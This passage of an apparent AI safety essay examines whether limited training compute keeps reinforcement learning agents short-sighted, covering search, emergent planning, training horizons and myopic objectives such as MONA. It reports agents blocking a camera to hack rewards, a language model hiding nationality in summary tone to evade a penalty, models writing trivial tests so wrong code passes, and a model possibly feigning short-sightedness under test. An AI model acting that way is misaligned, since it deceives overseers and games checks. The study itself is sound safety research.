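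In an earlier version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe a similar failure in a 2018 experiment. An agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* with learned rewards had to use a ladder to reach a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function already rewarded it for being in a promising position.

The proof assumes that people know the correct long-run values. Real raters will misjudge some states, and when they compare longer stretches of behavior, the learned reward mixes immediate reward with long-run value. An agent that looks only one step ahead on such rewards accounts for distant consequences only as far as its raters foresee them. This is less dangerous than foresight the agent develops on its own, because it has no reason to give up reward now for a later payoff that the raters did not anticipate.

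## How planning at run time extends a short-sighted value function

An agent with a model of its environment can use lookahead, searching through sequences of actions and using its learned values to score only the end of each sequence. It then looks ahead by the depth of the search plus the reach of the learned values, and a cap on training compute doesn't restrict the search depth. The compute argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes that an agent picks the action with the highest learned value.

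### Forty steps of search after ten sweeps

An agent that searches H steps ahead looks for the plan that maximizes the average of

r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(H−1) r_{H−1} + γ^H V(s_H)

where s_H is the state at the end of the search. It takes the first action of that plan and then searches again from the next state. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is equivalent to looking one step ahead with a better value function, the one that H − 1 more sweeps of value iteration would produce from V.

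If V came from k sweeps that started at zero, searching H − 1 steps ahead gives the function that k + H − 1 sweeps would have produced, and choosing the best action under that function looks one step further. With a correct model and a complete search, the agent therefore follows the optimal plan for the next k + H steps, although V covers only k.

In the corridor with γ = 0.99, a door gives 0.2 and ends the episode, and the 45th step forward gives a reward of 1. After ten sweeps, the learned value of walking on is zero, so an agent that relies on learned values alone takes the door. An agent that searches 40 steps ahead and scores every end state at zero also takes the door, because the reward comes five steps after the search stops. If the search scores its end states with the learned values instead, the state 40 steps ahead is worth 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. The search discounts this by 0.99⁴⁰,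 or about 0.67, which makes walking on worth about 0.64, so the agent walks on. It would still miss a reward on the 51st step, because the learned values extend the search by only ten steps.

Search helps a partly trained learner in the same way. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no search, the agent in the earlier corridor needed about 470 passes before it would walk past a door 50 steps from the reward. But after 100 passes, the state ten steps from the reward already had 55% of its correct value. A 40-step search from the door ends at that state, so with a correct model, the agent would value walking on at about 0.34 and pass the door.

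*Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) tested a similar combination on a simulated hopping robot whose target speed changed without notice. TD3, an algorithm that learns a critic and a policy, averaged a reward of −2.42 per step, even though it could also train on experience simulated with a correct model. A planner that optimized only the near future averaged −0.30, because it matched the target speed well but sometimes fell over. The paper's method, which planned with the same model and scored the end state of each plan with learned values, averaged 0.48.

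The method also searches deeper when several value networks give conflicting estimates for a state, or when their estimates fit the simulated rewards badly. Undertrained values are likely to have both problems, so this agent would search deepest in the situations where, according to the compute argument, it should be short-sighted.

### How much value error remains

A general bound limits how much an agent can lose through errors in its values. Let ε be the largest error in V at any state. Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so H − 1 sweeps reduce it to γ^(H−1) ε or less. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, cite an older result that an agent looking one step ahead on values with error ε loses at most 2γε/(1−γ) of the best possible return. Together these give

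loss ≤ 2γ^H ε / (1 − γ)

For a search of 50 steps, γ^H is about 0.61 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.005 at γ = 0.9. If ε is 1, the bound is about 121 at γ = 0.99 and 0.10 at γ = 0.9. A bound of 121 is uninformative in a corridor where the best possible return is below 1. Reducing it to 0.10 at γ = 0.99 would take a search of more than 750 steps.

An agent with γ = 0.99 need not be short-sighted when it uses a 50-step search, because the bound is for the worst case, in which the search ends at states where the values are most wrong. In the corridor with ten sweeps, the value at the end of the search was exactly right, and the agent recovered the full value of the reward. The figure for γ = 0.9 is small largely because the objective itself gives a reward 50 steps away a weight of only about 0.005.

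The bound assumes that the model is correct and that the search finds the best plan. Sikchi and colleagues prove a version that allows for errors in both. The effect of value error still shrinks with γ^H, but the effect of model error tends to grow with search depth because errors can build up over more simulated steps. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1 and values up to 100, extending the search from 10 steps to 50 lowers the weight on value error from 0.90 to 0.61 and makes the model-error term about four times as large.

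Lookahead is therefore most useful when the learned values are less accurate than the model. Sikchi and colleagues expect them to be less accurate when data are scarce, and in their experiments with simulated robots, agents that used lookahead needed much less experience. A small training budget may have the same effect on an agent's values, unless it also leaves the agent with a poor model.

### Training the values on search results

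An agent can also train its value function on the results of a search. If there is no approximation error, replacing every state's value with the result of a 40-step search from that state lets the value function account for rewards 40 steps further ahead. After 25 rounds, values that started at zero would account for rewards up to 1,000 steps ahead.

Training a value function on search results saves compute when the search examines only the states that matter and a network generalizes the results to other states. It saves none with a complete table, because a 40-step search from every state takes at least as much work as 40 sweeps through the table. Unlike n-step returns, search targets also don't include mistakes from recorded play, because a search can follow the best actions it finds.

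DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), which learned chess, shogi and Go, is the best-known system that trains on its own searches. Its network gives a probability for each move and a value for each position. Monte Carlo tree search uses the probabilities to choose which continuations to explore and the values to score the positions it reaches. According to *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains* (2019), the network learns its move probabilities from how many times the search tried each move, and its values from the stored games.

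AlphaZero trains its value function on the final results of games, so its values don't depend on slow bootstrapping. Search improves the values indirectly, by improving the play in the training games. MuZero, a 2019 successor, learns its own model of the environment. In Atari games, its value targets include estimates from its searches, so training adds information from those searches directly to the values.

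*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes AlphaZero as a form of *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, with search as the improvement step. Even after extensive training, AlphaZero plays much better with search than its network does alone, according to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Testing only the network would therefore underestimate the whole system.

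The effect of training on value errors depends on how the agent uses its search results. Efroni and colleagues show that if it uses search only to choose actions, and trains its values on m-step returns that bootstrap from the old estimates, a round of training can multiply the largest error by as much as γ^m + γ^H. With m = 1, H = 10 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 1.89, so the error could nearly double. If the returns instead bootstrap from the values the search has computed, the factor is at most γ^H, or 0.90 in this example, provided the starting values meet a consistency condition.

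Deeper search also reduces the number of successive value updates. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) bounds the loss in fixed-length tasks when each value update can be wrong by up to ε. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the bound is 2,000ε with one-step lookahead and 40ε with 50-step lookahead.

Developers may add lookahead to make an agent safer. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) presents a safeguard for agents that must avoid collisions. When the learned policy proposes an action that might leave no safe way out, a short search finds a safe alternative, using a learned Q-function to score the end of each plan. In one illustration, two routes round an obstacle look equally good within the search, but a puddle lies beyond the end of one. The Q-function scores that route lower, so the planner chooses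 the other.

The policy then learns from these plans. On 13 benchmarks, this system needed its safeguard 76% less often than the next best method and earned 29% higher returns. The developers wanted fewer collisions and better performance, and the system that achieved both also had a longer horizon.

### Planning inside a network that has no search code

An agent may plan even if nobody gave it a model or a search procedure. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

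The agent in these studies is a *recurrent* network, which keeps an internal memory from one step to the next. It runs its three layers three times on each board before making a move. It learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a policy and a critic but no explicit model of the game.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used *probes* to look for plans. Probes are simple linear models that predict something from a network's internal signals. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, and their predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

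To check that the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the agent's internal signals to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by walking the long way in 98.8% of cases and by pushing a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of a similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

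In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing the plan for a box changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases on average. The rate was 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without getting the box stuck.

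The agent also got extra time to think, seeing the same board for several steps before it could move. Six such steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and its plans became longer and more accurate. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, the agent otherwise put the first box on a target about four steps too early. More computation at run time therefore made its behaviour less short-sighted without changing its weights.

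The agent also learned to give itself more time to plan. Early in some levels, it walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at other times. Forcing it to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles.

Whether this counts as search is less certain. Bush and colleagues thought it strongly resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they gave examples of the agent dropping a blocked route for a longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network scores several complete plans and picks the best, though they had low confidence in this negative result.

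Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain part of the mechanism. Certain signals in the network each represent a move in one direction from one square. The network's weights link these moves into routes, which they extend one square at a time from both ends. When a route meets an obstacle, negative signals travel back along it and erase its last few steps. Erasing the network's memory of 59 groups of these signals cut its success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other groups. When the researchers strengthened the weights that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

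This network builds its routes while it plays, on boards it was not trained on, whereas one-step TD works back from a goal during training. Most of the benefit from extra thinking time developed fairly early, within the first 70 million training steps, and it then grew only slightly until about 200 million.

These experiments didn't test whether an agent whose critic is still short-sighted can plan beyond the critic's reach, which is the case that matters most to the compute argument. The agents trained on whole puzzles, with a bonus for finishing. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Even so, an inspector can't assume that an agent without search code does no lookahead.

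### Language models and long tasks

A language model can account for distant consequences without a trained critic. Its training text describes how mortgages, harvests and lawsuits turn out, so it can write a plan that allows for such outcomes before it acts. As with the pretrained game-playing policies, a limit on later training would not remove this knowledge, but a tight enough limit on pretraining would prevent the model from acquiring it.

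METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

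These figures measure task length in human time, which is different from how far ahead a model values outcomes. A five-hour programming job may consist of many small steps, each with a test that immediately shows whether it worked. And a model that can't finish such a job might still turn down a small benefit today because of something it expects next year. METR's results are evidence that models can carry out longer work, which a long-term plan may require, but not that they have long-term goals.

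### When search doesn't help

Search can fail to extend an agent's foresight if the model is poor. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it predicts the next 50 steps all correctly only about 8% of the time. Some mistakes won't matter, but when a distant reward depends on a precise series of actions, a single mistake can make the plan worthless.

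The number of possible plans is another obstacle. With two actions per step, there are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-step sequences. Checking a million per second, a program would take almost 13 days to make one decision. It can avoid much of this work when many sequences lead to the same few states, as in a simple corridor, but the number of distinct states is often enormous too.

AlphaZero searches only the moves that its network rates as promising. After little training, these ratings are poor, and the search may never try a sacrifice whose benefit comes 40 moves later. An undertrained agent could therefore stay short-sighted even with search, if the task has many branches and the agent has little compute at run time. Extra thinking time also has limits. The Sokoban agent, adapted to larger boards, solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, however much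 thinking time it had.

A developer who relied on limited training compute to keep an agent short-sighted would also need to limit its compute at run time. The owner of a deployed agent can often raise the run-time budget by changing a setting, without retraining, and has a reason to do so if the agent then performs better. Developers can also fix the search depth by design, but that is a different kind of limit from a small training budget.

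Finally, an agent that can foresee a distant outcome may still give it almost no weight. In the corridor with a reward on the 45th step, an agent with γ = 0.5 gives that reward a weight of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, so it takes the door for 0.2 even if its search finds the reward. This protection comes from the agent's short-sighted objective. An undertrained agent with γ = 0.99 has a far-sighted objective, so if its search finds the reward, it gives the reward its full weight of 0.64.

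For language models, the link between foresight and motive is less clear, as Ngo and Christiano's disagreement about long tasks showed. A model may accurately describe what a decision will cause in ten years without that affecting its choice.

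## How further training removes the limit

If an agent is short-sighted only because its training ended early, more training can make it far-sighted. In the corridor, reach grows in proportion to the number of passes. With α = 0.1, the agent has learned half the value of a state 100 steps from the reward after about 1,000 passes, and half the value of a state 500 steps away after about 5,000.

Reach stops growing when it covers the whole episode, or when discounting makes more distant rewards too small to matter. At γ = 0.99, the correct value of a state 500 steps from a reward of 1 is only 0.007, so the last few hundred steps of reach hardly affect the agent's choices. At γ = 0.999, the value is 0.61, so those steps matter a great deal.

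Training that relies on long sums of rewards instead of one-step bootstrapping can take a similar amount of training. In an experiment in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), networks learned to label handwritten digits, one per step, under objectives with different horizons. The experience needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with the horizon, so a horizon ten times as long took at most about ten times the experience. However, the digits did not depend on the network's earlier answers, so the task needed no exploration.

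More training can make a learned value function more far-sighted but doesn't guarantee it. On harder tasks, foresight may not grow in proportion to training. In Park and colleagues' robotics tasks, one-step TD gained little from five times as much training, except in the maze.

### Where further updates come from

The most obvious source of further training is fine-tuning, in which a developer resumes training from saved weights. A cap of 1,000 passes per run achieves little if five runs, each starting from the previous run's weights, add up to 5,000 passes. To enforce the limit, someone would have to count all the training since the weights were random, and continue that count for every copy of the weights.

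Developers can also make more updates without collecting more experience. Many agents store their experience and train on it repeatedly, and the *replay ratio* is the number of updates per step of new experience. DQN's is 0.25. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues used a ratio of 8 for BBF, an Atari agent, in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). Their benchmark allows 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, which gives 25,000 updates at DQN's ratio and 800,000 at BBF's. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports that more updates per step reduce the experience needed to reach a given score but increase total compute.

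Reusing data has limits, because networks can overfit to old data. To counter this, BBF resets its final layers every 40,000 updates and moves its earlier layers halfway back to random values, which presumably destroys some of what it has learned about distant rewards. With PPO in the video game Dota 2, OpenAI found that using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent competent play.

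An agent that keeps learning after deployment adds updates without anyone starting a new training run. A robot that acts ten times a second and updates once per action makes 864,000 updates a day. Five thousand passes through a 500-step corridor take 2.5 million updates, which the robot would make in under three days.

### How the training loss extends reach

All these extra updates tend to lengthen an agent's foresight, because the standard loss is based on the TD error. At a corridor state d steps from the reward, that error after n passes is

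γ^(d−1) · P(Binomial(n, α) = d − 1)

The errors are largest around the boundary between learned and unlearned states, where an estimate near zero has a target that already reflects the reward. Closer to the reward, the estimates already match their targets, and far beyond the boundary, estimates and targets are both zero. The update raises the estimate at the boundary, which raises the target for the state one step further back, so the error moves back too.

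Further training moves the boundary back until it reaches the start of the corridor or discounting makes the error negligible. Fine-tuning for another purpose with the same rewards and discount factor also reduces the error at the boundary, even if the developer doesn't intend to make the agent more far-sighted.

### OpenAI Five's lengthening horizon

Developers sometimes lengthen the horizon on purpose. OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, learned Dota 2 by playing against itself with PPO. Dota 2 games are between two teams of five and last about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019.

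During one training run, OpenAI (2018) raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. At the agent's 7.5 actions a second, this increased the time it took a future reward to lose half its weight from 46 seconds of game time to five minutes. The discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, rose from 67 to about 440 seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes the final system, reports horizons of 60 to 840 seconds over the project.

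The team also tested how the horizon affects play by taking a skilled agent with a horizon of 180 seconds (γ ≈ 0.9993) and resuming its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons produced higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains diminished. They started from a skilled agent because they expected skilled agents to plan over long horizons, but not agents trained from scratch. This expectation is consistent with the compute argument's account of early training.

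The last increase may not have been necessary. A second agent, Rerun, was trained with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Training Rerun took about a fifth as much compute, because the team already knew which settings worked.

The agent's experience reached the training computers in pieces of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play. Credit for rewards after the end of a piece had to come from the critic's estimate at that point, so a six-minute horizon required bootstrapping across more than ten pieces. At this scale, bootstrapping was fast enough to carry information over thousands of steps.

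Rerun learned some long-range information early in training. An extra output, trained to predict which side would win, also had to bootstrap from piece to piece. After 5,000 of Rerun's roughly 56,000 training iterations, its predictions already reflected, to some extent, which situations lead to victory. But predicting a win is easier than planning for one, since the side that is ahead usually wins. Early versions of the original OpenAI Five still favoured large fights over gathering resources for later. Also, a tenth of Rerun's training is still a large amount of compute.

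Other developers have made similar changes. BBF raises γ from 0.97 to 0.997 after each reset, which lengthens its discount horizon from about 33 steps to 333 and improves its scores. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents with a tool-use limit that rises to 75 turns as they improve. Starting with a lower limit saves compute because an unskilled agent tends to go wrong early in a long attempt and waste the remaining turns.

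### The case that long horizons stay expensive

A defender of the compute argument can accept all this and reply that developers won't have enough compute to train sufficiently on long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord gives figures for language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model predicts the next token and immediately learns the correct one. Ord estimates that this provides up to 16 bits of information per token at first and about 3 bits for most of training.

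When a model trains only on whether it succeeded, each episode provides at most one bit of information. It provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits per episode. Even a full bit amounts to only 0.0001 bits per token in an episode of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 in an episode of a million. Ord estimates that information per hour of training falls overall by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

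Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, argues in his report *Scheming AIs* that training a model on long-term results can take too long. Suppose a company wants a model that maximizes the company's profit over the next year. It could let the model act, wait a year and reward it according to the profit, but it would have to do this many times, and "there isn't enough time." More computers would help only partly. The company could run ten thousand copies of the model during the same year, but if their rewards come only at the end, it can improve the model just once before it has to wait again.

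### Whether cost is a dependable barrier

Ord's figures are upper limits on the information available, and he does not claim that they measure what a model learns. His main conclusion is that reinforcement learning probably won't produce as many unplanned abilities as pretraining did, though he expects it to remain good at teaching narrow skills in depth. A narrow skill may well include long-term planning. Changing a choice can also take little information. For example, learning to walk past one particular door takes a single bit.

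Developers can get more than one bit from an episode by giving partial credit, as Ord acknowledges. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) tests this on a series of independent arithmetic puzzles. If a model solves each puzzle 80% of the time, it solves ten in a row about 11% of the time and fifty in a row about once in 70,000 attempts. A reward given only for perfect runs therefore becomes exponentially rarer as the series gets longer. Giving credit for individual turns avoids this, and its advantage grew with the length of the series. The method requires checking each part, which is harder for a business plan than for arithmetic.

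Training on shorter tasks first can also reduce the compute needed. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school mathematics problems into chains, using each answer as a number in the next problem. They trained a small language model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding it only for the final answer.

| Training | Effect on longer chains |
|---|---|
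| Single problems only | Little or no improvement |
| Chains of five only | No improvement, because correct answers were too rare |
| One to five, in stages | Accuracy rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on chains of four, and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five |

Each stage made the next one feasible with limited compute. Training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four to 15.6%, even though the model had not yet trained on chains that long. Motwani and colleagues also argue mathematically that, under their assumptions, training in stages needs exponentially less experience than training on full-length chains from the start. But the absolute scores remained low, and the experiment measured only whether the model could finish a chain. It did not test whether the model would give up an immediate reward for a later one.

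Short tasks can't always replace long ones. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning only from recorded segments of a fixed length can leave good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. If two routes look the same for ten steps and differ only at step 50, scoring ten-step segments separately can't tell them apart. A developer needs a way to connect the segments, such as a value function.

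Bootstrapping can also shorten the wait that Carlsmith describes. A company with records of every stage of a business year can train a critic on all of them at once, and pass estimates from December back to January without waiting for another December. OpenAI Five learned this way, updating about once a minute although a game could take two hours. But the records must include what happens after the actions the agent is considering, and errors may build up as estimates are passed back.

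Running many simulations at once provides more experience per day but doesn't shorten the wait for a distant outcome. OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of games a day by running many games in parallel. In the final system, each game ran at about half speed, so a simulated year would have taken about two real years. A faster simulator would shorten the wait, if someone could build one that predicted the company's profits.

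Carlsmith suggests another way round the problem, which is to reward a model's short-term behaviour when people judge that it will lead to good long-term results. The model might learn to pursue those results, or only to please the judges. Any long-term goals it learns may not be the intended ones, because the judges can't foresee every consequence and may reward different goals equally.

Training cost is therefore a real barrier where results are slow, partial progress is hard to score, and neither records nor simulations cover the later stages. Elsewhere, developers can reduce the cost or pay it. OpenAI Five's developers had believed that long horizons would require fundamentally new methods, and they were surprised that a scaled-up version of an existing algorithm was enough. The cost barrier also weakens as budgets grow, and long tasks are valuable enough to give developers a reason to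 spend more.

### Why the change may go unnoticed

Developers usually watch the training loss and the average return, but neither measures reach. In a 200-step corridor with γ = 0.99, the agent still values a state 100 steps from the reward at practically zero after 500 passes, when the correct value is 0.37. By then the total squared TD error has fallen to about 1.5% of its starting value, so the loss curve could make training look almost complete. Over the next thousand passes, reach grows while the loss continues to fall smoothly.

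TD errors can also be small when value errors are large, as in the combination locks. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) reports the same mismatch in simulated control tasks. Networks trained directly to minimize this kind of error had the least of it, but their values were less accurate than those of networks trained with ordinary bootstrapped targets.

The return also gives poor warning of the change. An agent in a corridor with a door worth 0.2 earns 0.2 per episode until its choice changes, so the return stays flat while the learned values rise. If the training tasks don't contain such a choice, the return may never reveal that the values have changed. Forecasting from earlier results is also difficult. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that average return doesn't extrapolate well to larger budgets, although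 a rating based on the Elo system from chess does.

### A test with delayed rewards

A developer can test for the change directly by offering the agent a small reward now or a larger one d steps away, varying d, and recording the longest delay for which the agent still waits. The developer must switch off learning during the test, or the test will train the agent further.

The corridor gives an idea of the results to expect. The later reward is 1, γ is 0.99, α is 0.1, and the agent already knows what the door pays:

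| Passes | Longest wait when the door pays 0.2 | Longest wait when the door pays 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 53 steps | about 64 steps |
| 1,000 | about 99 | about 118 |
| 2,000 | about 160 | about 218 |
| 5,000 | about 161 | about 457 |

Comparing two door rewards helps identify the cause of the short-sightedness. A fully trained agent stops waiting when discounting makes the later reward worth less than the door's, at 161 steps for the larger door reward and 459 for the smaller. After 500 passes, the door's reward hardly affects how long the agent will wait, because the agent has learned almost no value for rewards more than about 60 steps away. This indicates that more training would lengthen its foresight, and after 5,000 passes the limit comes almost entirely from the discount factor.

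The tester also needs two controls. The first removes the later reward in an environment where the agent can tell that it is gone. An agent that still walks past the door may have inflated values or a habit of walking. The second removes the door and checks that the agent can reach the later reward, since an agent that can't find its way would take the door even if its values were far-sighted.

### What the test would miss

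A result for one corridor may not apply to another task, where the agent's values might generalize further or the necessary steps might be more familiar. The test also measures the agent's behaviour only under test conditions. An agent that passes with no search may fail when its owner allows it 40 steps of lookahead, and an agent whose critic is already far-sighted may pass because its policy does not yet reflect the critic's values.

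A system that understands its situation could also take the small reward because it recognizes the test and expects to gain from appearing short-sighted. A small value learner in a corridor can't do this, but a language model might.

Even a correct test result applies only to the weights tested. In the earlier corridor example, the agent took the door at pass 450 and walked past it at pass 490, so a developer would have to repeat the test after every round of training, and often while the agent learns in deployment. Testing long delays is also slow. A developer would need a year to find out whether an agent will wait that long for a reward, unless they can simulate the delay convincingly.

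## A limit from compute compared with a limit in the objective

Further training lengthens an undertrained agent's foresight because it reduces the one-step TD error that remains at the boundary between learned and unlearned states. A myopic objective, by contrast, gives no weight to rewards beyond its cutoff, so an estimate that ignores them is already correct, and an update that included them would increase the loss. Training ten times as long makes the agent better at earning reward within the cutoff but doesn't move the cutoff.

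Developers can build a cutoff into the value functions, the planner or the training signal.

### A separate value function for each horizon

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single value function with a numbered series. The function V^h predicts the total reward over the next h steps and learns by the update

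V^h(s) ← V^h(s) + α[r + γV^(h−1)(s′) − V^h(s)], for h = 1, 2, …, H

V^0 is always zero, so V^1 learns only the immediate reward. The target for V^2 is the immediate reward plus the discounted V^1 of the next state, so V^2 covers two rewards. Each further function adds one more, up to V^H, which is the last function and covers H rewards. In ordinary TD, the same function appears on both sides of the update, so every pass can make it cover more rewards.

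In the corridor with the door, suppose all estimates start at zero and H is 40. Up to 40 steps from the reward, V^40 learns the same values as ordinary TD, at the same speed, but beyond that its values stay at exactly zero. The ordinary agent began walking past a door 50 steps from the reward after about 470 passes, but this agent would still take the door after 470 million passes. With H = 50, it would switch at the same time as the ordinary agent. Before the ordinary agent switches, an inspector who saw only the learned values could hardly tell the limited agent from the ordinary one, and would have to read the training code to find the limit.

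The number of value functions caps the horizon only in the one-step version. If each update sums n rewards before it bootstraps, a horizon of H steps needs only H/n functions, so 20 functions with n = 50 cover 1,000 steps. A Monte Carlo version needs only one function for any horizon. An inspector therefore has to check how many rewards each target sums as well as the number of functions.

De Asis and colleagues designed the method to make learning stable, not to make agents safe. They consider it an advantage that developers can add horizons later, since the existing value functions already supply the targets for the new one. Run-time search would also let an agent plan beyond the limit, as it does with an undertrained critic.

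### A planner whose world ends after N steps

The short-horizon agent in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* keeps improving a learned model of its environment. To choose an action, it uses the model to find the best plan in a deliberately false version of the world that ends after N steps. It then takes that plan's first action in the real world. More data make its predictions more accurate, but it never counts rewards after step N.

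Unlike the search agents discussed earlier, this planner doesn't use a learned value function to score the end of each plan. A developer who added such a score to improve performance would remove the cutoff without changing N.

According to the paper, the agent's myopia would also give people an advantage if they ever had to fight it, presumably because the agent would not prepare for moves more than N steps ahead.

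### One-step training with an overseer's foresight

A strict cutoff makes an agent useless for work that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to restore that usefulness without training on later rewards. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state, training favours the action with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its results, so the agent can learn a long plan only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

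MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its developers did not want. It doesn't address reward hacking that takes only one step.

One experiment used a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the developers expect the agent to score once. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues trained agents by value iteration and based the approval on the values of a policy that pushes in only one box. The one-step agent learned to score once, while agents with long optimization horizons learned to block the camera.

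The same difference appeared with PPO, averaged over ten runs. When PPO started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA trained the habit away in about as many steps as it took to learn the right behaviour from scratch. Limiting compute by stopping ordinary training early can't remove a far-sighted habit that the agent already has.

Another experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to assess invented loan applications in two steps. The model first summarized an application, and a second model penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The first model then accepted or rejected the loan from its summary alone, earning 1 for matching the application's label and −1 otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues labeled every Welsh applicant "accept" and every English applicant "reject". Accepting only applicants whose income exceeded their expenses would match the label just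 70% of the time, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Score for loan decisions | Above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Penalty for mentioning nationality | Almost none | Almost none |
| Effect of changing only the nationality | Much lower score | Almost none |

Under ordinary training, the model encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant. The reward for the decision also reinforced summaries that made the decision easier. MONA trained each summary only on its own score, so it did not reward the model for encoding nationality in the summary.

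The penalty seems to have mattered little. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign in one experiment, rewarding mentions of nationality, the ordinary model still hid the information instead of stating it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality. MONA's good result may therefore depend partly on how the model behaved before this training.

### Whether stopping early would have worked

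The most direct test of the compute argument would compare MONA with ordinary training stopped early. Farquhar and colleagues do not report this comparison, but a control experiment in the gridworld comes close. They set the approval to zero everywhere and varied the number of sweeps of value iteration. By their description of the algorithm, this is ordinary value iteration stopped early, which is exactly the case the compute argument describes.

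Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. With very few sweeps, it avoided the hack but also failed the task. An intermediate number of sweeps might produce an agent that scores once but hasn't yet found the hack, because blocking the camera takes extra steps. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, agents with longer horizons stayed safe. But to choose the number of sweeps, a developer would have to know the length of the shortest hack, and Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody will know this in practice. The same uncertainty affects the choice of cutoff in a myopic objective.

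Slow bootstrapping could hardly have helped in the loan task, because the reward had to propagate back only one step. Stopping training early would also have left some of the unwanted behaviour in place, because the model first learned to slant its summaries in a way that influenced even an untrained copy of the decision-maker. It later learned a code that its own trained decision-maker could read better.

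In one programming task, models wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and were rewarded for passing their own tests. At 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary model's programs were improving and the training curves did not yet clearly show cheating, but its tests were already narrower than the MONA model's. After about 500 steps, it was writing trivial tests and wrong programs that passed them. Stopping at the earlier point might have produced a fairly useful model, but the developers could identify that point only in hindsight.

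### Far-sighted reasoning under a myopic objective

A one-step objective limits what training rewards, not how far ahead the agent thinks. Richard Ngo made this argument in an online debate about myopic training in 2020. Any approval function M(s, a) is also the correct Q-function for some far-sighted agent, whose reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

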